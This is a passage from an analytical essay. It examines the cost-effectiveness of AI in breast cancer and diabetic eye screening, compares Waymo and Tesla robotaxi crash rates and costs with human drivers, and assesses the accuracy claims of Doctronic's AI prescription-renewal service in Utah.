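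A lower price for human readings might change this result. £25.11 pays for roughly 20 minutes of a radiologist's time at the salary Hill and Roadevin use. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) assume that a radiologist reads 29 women's scans an hour, or one every two minutes, at €2.70 each. They add that an earlier British study assumed a similar speed, which would put the price of a British reading at a little over £4, about the same as the €4.80 an outside company charges in Sweden. At that price, AI alone would save about £9 per woman instead of £160, and a health loss at the lower end of the interval would outweigh that saving.

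The right figure is probably in between. Radiologists have duties other than reading, and the £25.11 allows for temporary staff and settling disagreements. But the paper's interval for the saving, £158.27 to £160.83, is much too narrow. A 1 percent change in the price of a human reading would move the saving outside it. The model's 100 percent probability that AI alone is the best value therefore deserves little weight.

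### Sweden: when AI saves nothing on reading

Lyth and colleagues simulated screening 1,000 women every two years from age 40 to 74. In their main scenario, one radiologist reads the 70 percent of scans that the software scores as low-risk, and two read the rest. This avoids 11,810 human readings and saves €20,703, but the software costs €20,840, so reading is no cheaper. The overall saving of €59,320 comes from treating fewer advanced cancers. The women also gain 10.8 quality-adjusted life years in total.

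In another scenario, software alone clears the low-risk scans, as in the Spanish trial, and one radiologist reads the others. This saves the most on screening, €29,376, but cuts the gain from 10.8 QALYs to 5.2. Compared with the main scenario, the programme saves about €30,000 on screening and loses 5.6 QALYs, a saving of about €5,300 for each QALY lost. A health service that would pay €50,000 to gain a QALY should not give one up to save €5,300. Greater use of AI is therefore the worse choice in Sweden, although Lyth and colleagues also relied on ScreenTrustCAD to estimate how many cancers it would miss.

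Lyth and colleagues probably overestimate the health gain from AI in Sweden. They assumed that every extra cancer found with AI would otherwise have become an interval cancer, and this roughly halves the number of interval cancers in their model. They took their detection rates from early results of the MASAI trial, which later found only 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI. Scaling the benefit down in proportion leaves about 2.7 QALYs and a saving of about €15,000. AI-supported reading would still be better than double reading, but by a much smaller margin.

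### Singapore: fewer misses and a higher bill

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI alone is the most expensive strategy. Its model covers 10,000 women for 50 years from the age of 50. The women are offered screening every two years until 69, and 40 percent attend.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone |
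|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69.1% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% |
| Misses | 144 | 131 | 85 |
| False alarms | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,097 |
| Total cost (Singapore dollars) | 19.18 million | 18.86 million | 20.53 million |
| QALYs gained over two radiologists | | 15.9 | 72.0 |

In the Singapore model, AI alone decides whom to recall. This cuts the cost of a scan from S$110 to S$80, but the extra follow-up tests and treatment cost S$1.35 million more than the cheaper scans save. Follow-up costs don't outweigh the savings in the British model because its figures for AI alone come from a trial in which radiologists discussed every scan the software flagged and dismissed most of them.

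Goh and colleagues call one radiologist plus AI the most cost-effective strategy, but at their own threshold of S$50,000 per QALY, AI alone yields S$2.25 million more net monetary benefit than current practice, while one radiologist plus AI yields S$1.11 million more. They acknowledge that AI alone probably becomes the better choice above a threshold of about S$35,000 to S$40,000.

There is still a good reason to hesitate over AI alone, because the model includes the cost of the tests that follow a false alarm but apparently not the woman's anxiety. AI alone causes 2,872 more false alarms than one radiologist plus AI. If each one were as bad for the woman as losing three days of full health, the two strategies would be equally good, and some women wait longer than three days for a biopsy result.

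Goh and colleagues also cite an American model in which AI helps radiologists read three-dimensional mammograms, at a cost of $303,279 per QALY. This is similar to the British result for two readers plus AI. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so the software has no second reading to replace and its price is an extra cost.

### Why the three models disagree

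The models differ in reading costs and in the health benefit of finding a cancer. The last row of this table shows the QALYs gained per extra cancer found at screening. The British and Swedish figures are for AI working with radiologists, and the Singapore figure is for AI alone.

| | Britain | Sweden | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reading | £25.11 | €2.70 | S$17.50 |
| AI, per scan | £5.91 | €1.90 | S$5.00 |
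| QALYs per extra cancer found | 0.09 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

These ratios are crude because they also include the effects of false alarms, and the countries screen at different ages and intervals. But those factors can't easily explain a nearly thirtyfold difference. The difference matters most for Britain, where all 4,621 cancers that two readers find per 100,000 women would be worth about 400 QALYs, or £8 million, at 0.09 QALY each. Using AI alone saves £16 million. On this rough extrapolation, which ignores treatment costs, software that found no cancers could still be more cost-effective than two human readers.

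That result reflects the value the model puts on screening more than it reflects AI. Hill and Roadevin did not design their model to compare screening with no screening, and they note that the value of AI in screening depends on the value of the programme. If each cancer found were worth 2.5 QALYs, as in Singapore, AI alone would lose its advantage once it found 7 percent fewer cancers than two readers. That shortfall is the lower end of the confidence interval in ScreenTrustCAD.

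### Clearing the easy cases and pricing a miss by lawsuits

Instead of modelling health, a clinic can ask which strategy costs it least. Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, compare three strategies for American breast screening, where one radiologist reads each scan. With *expert alone*, the radiologist reads everything. With *automation*, software decides whom to recall. With *delegation*, software clears the scans that score below a threshold and a radiologist reads the rest. Under delegation, the expected cost per scan is

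The expected cost per patient is the cost of the software + share sent to a radiologist × cost of a reading + share recalled × cost of follow-up + share of cancers missed × prevalence × expected cost of a lawsuit.

The best strategy depends partly on the *critical prevalence*, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. If a clinic had to treat everyone alike, recalling everyone would cost one follow-up per person, and clearing everyone would cost one lawsuit per person with cancer. These totals are equal at the critical prevalence. When cancer is rarer than that, a clinic needs good evidence of cancer to justify a recall, while at higher prevalence it needs good evidence that a patient is cancer-free to justify an all-clear.

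Ahsen and colleagues put the cost of follow-up at between $1,224 and $2,612 and the cost of a missed cancer at between $756,156 and $1,157,866. The critical prevalence is therefore between 0.11 and 0.35 percent. They use a prevalence of 0.127 percent for breast cancer, near the bottom of that range. As software improves, the best strategy usually moves from expert alone to delegation and then to automation. Below the critical prevalence, if the radiologists are not very accurate, the best strategy can move directly from expert alone to automation.

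They then tested the strategies on 25,657 past mammograms, using 18 programs from a contest whose organisers had offered a million dollars for beating radiologists. None of the programs did, but delegating to the best one still lowered the cost per scan from $553.10 to $456.53, or 17.5 percent, when software and lawsuits were expensive. When both were cheap, the cost fell from $497.92 to $343.69, a saving of 31 percent, though the abstract gives 30.1. A program that is worse than a radiologist overall can still be useful for picking out scans that are almost certainly normal.

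The estimated savings are probably somewhat too high. Ahsen and colleagues chose the best threshold for each program on the same scans they used to measure its cost, whereas a clinic has to choose a threshold before it sees the results. Their price for a human reading, $167.04, also appears to include taking the X-ray, which the clinic must pay for even if a program reads it.

Another limitation is that Ahsen and colleagues define the cost of a miss as the expected cost of litigation, not the harm to the patient. That expected cost should allow for patients who never sue, but they use the average payout per claim, as if every missed cancer led to a claim. If only one in ten did, the expected cost would fall to about $76,000 and the critical prevalence would rise to at least 1.6 percent. The clinic would then save money by clearing more scans, though a missed cancer would harm the patient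 just as much as before. Because the clinic does not bear the full cost of that harm, its cheapest threshold can be wrong for its patients.

Some independent evidence supports dividing the work this way. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar conclude from an experiment that it is usually best to give a case either to a person or to AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI, because people make mistakes when they combine the software's information with their own. The higher detection rate of AI-assisted radiologists in MASAI is evidence against this conclusion.

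### Diabetic eye screening: when access matters most

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. But only about 66 percent of American patients follow the screening guidelines, according to ADA Meeting News' *Specialists explain how to maximize impact of AI-enabled diabetes-related retinopathy screening*. Software that reads retinal photographs in a family doctor's office can give a result before the patient leaves, without a second appointment at an eye clinic.

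Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann (2026), in *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams*, modelled the use of AI for these exams in American health systems. In their model, AI led to 3 times as many completed screenings as referral to an eye care professional, 3.6 to 3.8 times as many correct detections, and 7.5 to 8 times as many patients starting treatment. Dividing each figure by the one before attributes a factor of 3 to screening more people, about 1.25 to more detections per completed screening, and about 2 to better follow-up. Comparing accuracy on the same photographs would therefore not measure most of this benefit.

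Even so, AI was not always the best value. Cameras and software have fixed costs, so the result depended on how many patients each site screened and how much the health system would pay per patient over five years. In a small network willing to pay $400, AI with a handheld camera was best only at sites with more than 2,282 patients. Below that, sending the photographs to a remote human grader was better. In a large system willing to pay $800, the eye care professional was best at every volume tested. A related model in *Cost-effectiveness of AI for pediatric diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Dai and colleagues) covers children, and Ophthalmology Times Europe (2025) reports that AI broke even in that model at 241 patients a year.

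AI's cost-effectiveness advantage can disappear when patients have the same access to screening without it. Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 economic studies in *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. In one study, from Shanghai, patients had their photographs taken locally whether software or a remote expert graded them. AI cost $9.60 per screening and the expert $10.10, but AI's sensitivity was 80.5 percent, compared with an assumed 100 percent for the expert, and AI was not cost-effective. Assuming that human graders missed no cases biased the comparison against AI, but a saving of 50 cents per screening can offset few extra missed cases.

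The comparator matters just as much in *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening for diabetic retinopathy in rural China*. AI screening gained 0.16 QALY per person over no screening, at about $1,100 per QALY. Compared with screening by an ophthalmologist, it gained about 0.04 QALY and cost $35 less. The comparison with no screening is the relevant one for a village without an ophthalmologist.

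More treatment also does not translate directly into less blindness. An earlier American model, in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes* (Channa, Wolf and colleagues, 2023), estimated that 1,535 of every 100,000 patients would lose vision within five years with AI screening, compared with 1,625 with eye care professionals. The difference is 90 patients, or about 6 percent. The benefit may grow over a longer period because the disease usually progresses slowly.

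The assumptions about access also need better evidence. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* points out that the economic models lack real-world data on how many people attend screening and follow-up. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins clinics and found that more at-risk patients reached eye care with AI screening. This finding supports the assumed direction of the effect, but clinics that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also improve follow-up.

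### Costs the models leave out

None of the three national breast screening models includes a cost for rare failures or lawsuits, and all three keep the software's accuracy fixed for decades. Hill and Roadevin mention that accuracy may change, but discuss only improvement. Ahsen and colleagues include the cost of lawsuits, but not rare failures or changes in accuracy over time. Leigh and colleagues found that few of the eye-screening studies modelled software errors, outages or unusable photographs.

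One example of a rare failure is the month-long fault described earlier, in which software clears every scan and a programme screening 10,000 women a month misses 70 cancers. If each miss loses two QALYs, the fault costs £2.8 million at £20,000 per QALY. At Hill and Roadevin's prices, AI alone saves about £440,000 a month, so one such fault about every six months would cancel the saving. If a human reading costs only a little over £4, the monthly saving is about £25,000 and one fault every nine years would cancel it, a rate that nobody has enough experience with scans that no human reads to rule out.

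The British result is more sensitive to legal costs. With AI alone, about 4,240 of every 100,000 women in the model have a cancer that screening does not find, because the software misses it, it appears between screens or the woman did not attend. The £16 million saving would disappear if one in 26 of these women won £100,000 that she would not have won if a person had read her scan. Hill and Roadevin count costs to the health service, which would have to pay this compensation. A contract can shift this cost to the software's maker. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening system, accepts liability for the system's results, and describes this arrangement as exceptional. The buyer presumably pays for some of that protection through the price.

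Drift matters most where the result depends on specificity. Goh and colleagues varied their model's inputs by up to 10 percent and found that the specificity of AI-assisted reading had the largest effect, enough to turn the saving into an extra cost. A new X-ray machine or a software update could cause such a change. Researchers had to reset the threshold of Google's system for new scans, for example. A programme can detect a rise in false alarms within weeks by tracking its recall rate, but it may not notice a fall in sensitivity for years.

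## Crash and cost records of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis already have an operating record, whereas economic models have to assume how a system will perform over many years. American operators must report crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo, the largest of them, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Researchers can divide Waymo's crashes by its miles and compare the result with the crash rate for human drivers.

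### Three comparisons with human drivers

The largest comparison is Waymo's own, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes in which anyone reported an injury, 841 (82 percent) fewer than expected for human drivers over the same distance. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers.

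Waymo builds its human baseline from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) used this approach after the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

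*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. It began with 977 incidents that operators of automated vehicles had reported between 2021 and 2024. Many were trivial, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers kept the 736 that were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

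An older study, Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), used insurance claims. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re counted nine liability claims for property damage and two for injury over 25.3 million driverless miles. Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims against human drivers implied 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. People usually claim against the driver they think caused the crash, so liability claims are a rough measure of fault. The other two studies count every crash, whoever caused it.

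| | Waymo | IIHS | Swiss Re |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50.0 million | 25.3 million |
| Event counted | Crash with a reported injury | Crash worth reporting to police | Liability claim for injury |
| Driverless rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 | 1.03 |
| Difference | −82% | −68% | −92% |

The Swiss Re figure is the least certain of the three because it is based on only two insurance claims, both still open when Waymo published the result. So few claims are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 72 to 99 percent.

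### San Francisco and Austin

The next table gives Teoh and colleagues' results by city. The last column shows Waymo's own comparison, which covers a longer period and includes only crashes with injuries.

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | Waymo's own figure (injuries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −90% |
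| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −84% |

Austin is the only city where Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but two crashes in 555,000 miles are weak evidence. The true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its human-driver baseline.

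Estimates for San Francisco differ mainly in the crash rate they use for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues find 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's baseline is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the first figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, whereas Waymo's baseline gives the most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive.

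Waymo's baseline seems closer to the right comparison, since a robotaxi replaces a human driver on those same streets. But it needs more modelling, and a reader who distrusts the modelling can use the other baseline. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is still 47 percent below the lower human figure.

### Other disputes about the baseline

NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, but robotaxi operators report almost all of theirs. Waymo therefore uses the NHTSA estimate to adjust the human injury rate upwards. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent, so most of the reduction does not come from the adjustment.

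Teoh and colleagues avoid estimating unreported crashes, but their method depends on judging what a reasonable person would report. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if they had misjudged 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they considered too minor. A smaller error is quite possible. The reports mention police involvement in 16 percent of the incidents they judged too minor, and in only 68 percent of those they were confident a person would report. If these shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, counting the crashes with police involvement would give about 82 crashes instead of 64, which would put Waymo's rate about 60 percent below the human rate instead of 68 percent.

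Another objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. None of the five cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. Both studies of crash rates exclude freeways, but nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of crashes by human drivers. Crashes on slow streets tend to be milder, so this difference probably improves Waymo's record on serious injuries more than its overall crash rate. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers, which suggests that its cars do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

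Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, the reduction would have been about 74 percent. Running a car empty spares people from injury, but it also adds traffic without transporting anyone.

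The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Passengers choosing between a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi would want to know how robotaxis compare with professional drivers. Waymo says no public source gives the crashes and mileage of taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Chen and Shladover (2024) made a narrower comparison with Uber drivers in San Francisco. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars that have automatic emergency braking and similar features. Waymo's advantage barely changed, with 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

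Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software, so a good average could hide a recent decline in safety, but there is little sign of one so far. The reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent at the end of 2025 and was unchanged in June 2026, after another 100 million miles. Those six months account for over a third of all the miles, so the overall figure would have changed if the cars had become much more dangerous. The software's record on city streets is weak evidence of its safety on freeways, which California barred the cars from in November 2026.

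Waymo's involvement is a reasonable worry, since the company wrote one of these comparisons, helped write another and supplied the mileage for all three. Outsiders can check much of the work, because anyone can download Waymo's data and the crash reports are public. The mileage is harder to check, but Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study would match the human rate only if the company had driven 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported, which is hard to believe.

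### Braking for nothing and missing a hazard

In driving, a false negative is a hazard that the car misses or treats as harmless, such as a closed lane it mistakes for an open one. A false positive is needless braking or stopping. Nobody can calculate a car's sensitivity and specificity from crash records alone, because those records leave out the hazards it handled correctly and the times it correctly kept driving on an empty road.

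Crash counts capture missed hazards much better than needless braking. A missed hazard often causes a crash, but needless braking usually delays other drivers by a few seconds and leaves no record. A system that stopped far too often could therefore have an excellent crash rate.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and injured someone or set off an airbag. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. In two of the crashes, another driver rear-ended a Waymo that may have braked unnecessarily, once after it detected an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

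In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near San Francisco that it was not qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would leave this crash out even if it included freeways, because it counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. The rule is fair in one sense, since police records also leave out human drivers who cause a crash without being part of the collision. But it excludes some of the worst effects of stopping in the wrong place, which a liability claim could still capture.

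Rear-end crashes give some indirect evidence about whether Waymo's cars brake needlessly. The cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human baseline, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear ones. Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the car ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40 percent less often than they did into human-driven cars, though this difference could be due to chance.

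Sudden braking may explain why this improvement is smaller, but a car waiting at a red light can do little about a driver behind it who fails to stop. In Understanding AI's review, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of the 78 crashes, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Rear-end crashes can also make up a larger share of Waymo's crashes even though its cars have fewer of them per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, points out that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total when its rate falls by more than the total does. Conversely, a type whose rate falls by less than the total becomes a larger share.

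Most harm from needless stopping involves no collision. Understanding AI cites a passenger who said a Waymo blocked a highway on-ramp in Miami for 45 minutes after reaching the edge of its service area. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and adds that such incidents rarely appear in the federal crash data.

A rough calculation suggests how often robotaxis would have to stop needlessly for the delays to outweigh the benefit of avoiding crashes. NHTSA estimates that American crashes did nearly $1.4 trillion of total harm in 2019, or about 44 cents for every mile driven. Avoiding four-fifths of that harm would be worth about 35 cents a mile. If a needless stop holds up ten cars for half a minute each, and people value their time at $20 an hour, the stop costs about $1.70. A robotaxi would therefore have to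 make one every five miles to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, but the calculation treats all delay as equally harmful, and blocking an ambulance for two minutes could kill someone.

### Deaths

At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 a Tesla going about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a 27-year-old man, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. The motorcyclist described earlier died that September. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Another vehicle played a large part in all three deaths. Waymo does not list deaths separately from serious injuries, so there may be others.

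Waymo's record suggests a lower fatal crash rate than that of human drivers and makes a much higher one unlikely, but its mileage is still too small to show how large any reduction is. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six. Two of the three known fatal crashes happened within that distance. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, it would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. If one fatal crash had gone uncounted, that probability would rise to 15 percent.

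Waymo has simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it took the place of the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but they cannot measure deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

### Tesla's shorter record

Other operators' records are harder to interpret. The IIHS article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo published the mileage needed for the IIHS study. In China, Apollo Go has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but Understanding AI reports that the government does not publish crash data.

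Tesla has released some mileage figures, and its record looks worse than Waymo's. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so its robotaxis crashed about four times as often. Another estimate for human drivers is one crash every 500,000 miles, which would mean the robotaxis crashed more than eight times as often.

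The second comparison is probably unfair. The 500,000-mile figure is close to the number of miles driven nationally per crash, but most crashes involve two or more vehicles. If each vehicle is counted separately, as in the robotaxi figure, a human driver has a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. Tesla's reports also include incidents that an ordinary driver would never report to the police. But Tesla also had an advantage, because its cars carried safety monitors. Electrek found that one was present in all 17 crashes Tesla reported up to March 2026.

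Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analysis by a critic of the company, counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles up to September, or about 12 per million miles. Waymo's rate in the IIHS data is about 7.4 per million miles, counting crashes of every severity, and most of those crashes date from when operators had to report even the lightest contact. Tesla's rate therefore seems to be higher than Waymo's.

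It is much less clear whether Tesla's crash rate is higher than the human rate, despite Motorhead's title. If only 17 percent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a person to report, as with Waymo's, its rate would be about two per million miles, below the human rate of 3.48 in Austin. If all of them were that serious, the rate would be more than three times the human rate. Finding out would require reading each crash description, as Teoh and colleagues did for the earlier period.

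In July 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead finds three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the federal reports, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

### What a driverless ride costs

Waymo publishes far more about its crashes than about its costs, so any estimate of its cost per ride is rough. Its mileage does give an idea of how much each car is used. The cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 556,000 a day. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) put the fleet at 4,000 cars in October. The fleet was probably smaller earlier in the year, so each car drove an average of at least about 140 miles a day. At an assumed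 15 miles an hour, that is a little over nine hours of driving, about as much as one person does in a long shift. The cars could in principle drive much more, but they are limited by charging time and passenger demand.

The next table combines that mileage with invented prices. A human driver costs $25 an hour. A driverless car costs $100,000 more than an ordinary one and lasts five years. One remote worker, paid $30 an hour, helps 15 cars when they get stuck. The operator also pays for cleaning, charging and parking, which a human driver would otherwise handle.

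| Cost per mile driven | Human driver | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | $1.67 | $0 |
| Extra cost of the vehicle | $0 | $0.39 |
| Remote staff | $0 | $0.13 |
| Cleaning, charging and parking | $0 | $0.15 |
| Total | $1.67 | $0.67 |

At these prices, each driverless mile costs $1 less, but the saving depends heavily on the price of the car. Claims Journal reports that Waymo plans to use a $5 billion loan to expand to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, or about $310,000 for each additional car. Some of the loan will presumably pay for depots and expansion into new cities, but if each car cost $310,000 more than an ordinary one, the saving would fall to 17 cents a mile.

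Remote staff could cost much more too. Waymo's remote workers advise the car, which drives itself. Tesla also uses remote drivers who take control, and Motorhead found five crashes that happened while one was driving. A person steering one car cannot help 14 others, so a service that often needs remote driving saves less on wages.

The table also leaves out engineers, mapping and testing, which cost about the same no matter how many rides the company sells. Waymo was driving about 200 million miles a year in early 2026, so saving $1 a mile would cover about $200 million of these costs a year. Waymo very likely spends more than that, since it raised $16 billion from investors in 2026 in addition to the loan. If it had 20,000 cars, each driving as much per day as its cars do now, the same saving would cover about $1 billion a year.

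Driverless rides probably don't yet cost less to provide than human-driven ones once development costs are included, though an additional ride may already cost less. Fares are not reliable evidence of cost. An operator may sell rides below cost to win customers, or charge more than a human-driven service because some passengers prefer to ride alone.

If this is right, Waymo's cars appear to make fewer harmful errors at a higher total cost. That makes the pattern in transport so far the opposite of the one in the invented screening programme, where the AI systems saved money but made more errors. The 35 cents a mile saved by avoiding crashes would justify some of the extra cost, but it comes to only about $70 million a year at the mileage of early 2026, and most of it goes to people other than Waymo.

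## Records of AI services that treat patients

An AI service that renews prescriptions in Utah costs patients very little and is open at any hour. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first in the United States to have clinical authority without human oversight, although doctors were still checking its decisions months after it opened. It had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September 2026, whereas Waymo's crash record covers 271 million miles. The service's record is too short to show how often it harms patients.

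### A $4 renewal

Doctronic's service renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) sets out the steps. The patient proves her identity online and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. It then asks her whether the medicine is working and whether she has had side effects, allergies, other medicines or recent changes in her health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the request to a doctor. The software may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug.

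Medical Economics (2026) reports that the $4 fee covers checking the patient's identity and retrieving records, and that patients the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a doctor. Doctronic usually charges $39 for a video visit. In the first five months, the AI passed 28 percent of cases to a doctor. If each of those led to a visit that cost the company $39, the visits alone would average about $11 per request. The fee is therefore a poor guide to the cost per case, and it may rise once the company has to cover its costs.

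Under the agreement, doctors review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any renewal goes to a pharmacy. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they are sent, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. Medical Economics describes a stricter rule, in which doctors check the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so the stricter rule would require doctors to check at least 2,250 decisions in advance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the service was still in its first phase seven months after it started.

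Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that Doctronic gave the state and that KUER, a Utah radio station, published on October 22. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter, so most requests did not end in the quick, cheap renewal that the service promises. Yet in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The two figures probably count different things. Many requests may have ended before the AI made a recommendation, for example because the patient gave up or the software could not read the label.

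### What 97 percent agreement means

Doctronic says its AI agrees with doctors 97 percent of the time. According to Fierce Healthcare, this figure is the share of the AI's recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors approved. The first doctor to review each case agreed 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the first doctor wanted more information, which TechTarget says included laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case.

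This method can only raise the score, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. If the second doctor's opinions had been unrelated to the first's, the score would have reached about 99 percent. It reached only 97 percent, so the two doctors tended to doubt the same renewals, which makes those doubts harder to dismiss as personal preference. Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both doctors disagreed with the AI.

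When the AI passed a case to a doctor instead, the reviewing doctors thought it was right in 69 percent of cases and overly cautious in 31 percent. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 cases and counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it.

| | Doctors would renew | Doctors would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 698 | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 87 | 193 |

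The 22 correspond to misses and the 87 to false alarms. With the doctors' opinion as the standard, the AI caught 193 of 215 doubtful cases, a sensitivity of 90 percent, and its specificity was 89 percent. If the first doctor's opinion is the standard instead, misses rise from 22 to 65 and sensitivity falls to 75 percent. The headline figure of 97 percent leaves out the cases that the AI passed on, so it doesn't show either sensitivity.

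Even these rates measure how often doctors agreed with the AI, not how often it was wrong. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't know that her kidneys have begun to fail, the AI may renew her medicine and the doctor, reading the same answers, may approve it. The case then counts as agreement, even if the medicine is no longer safe for her. If a doctor instead asks for a blood test that turns out normal, the case counts as a disagreement, even though the renewal would have done no harm.

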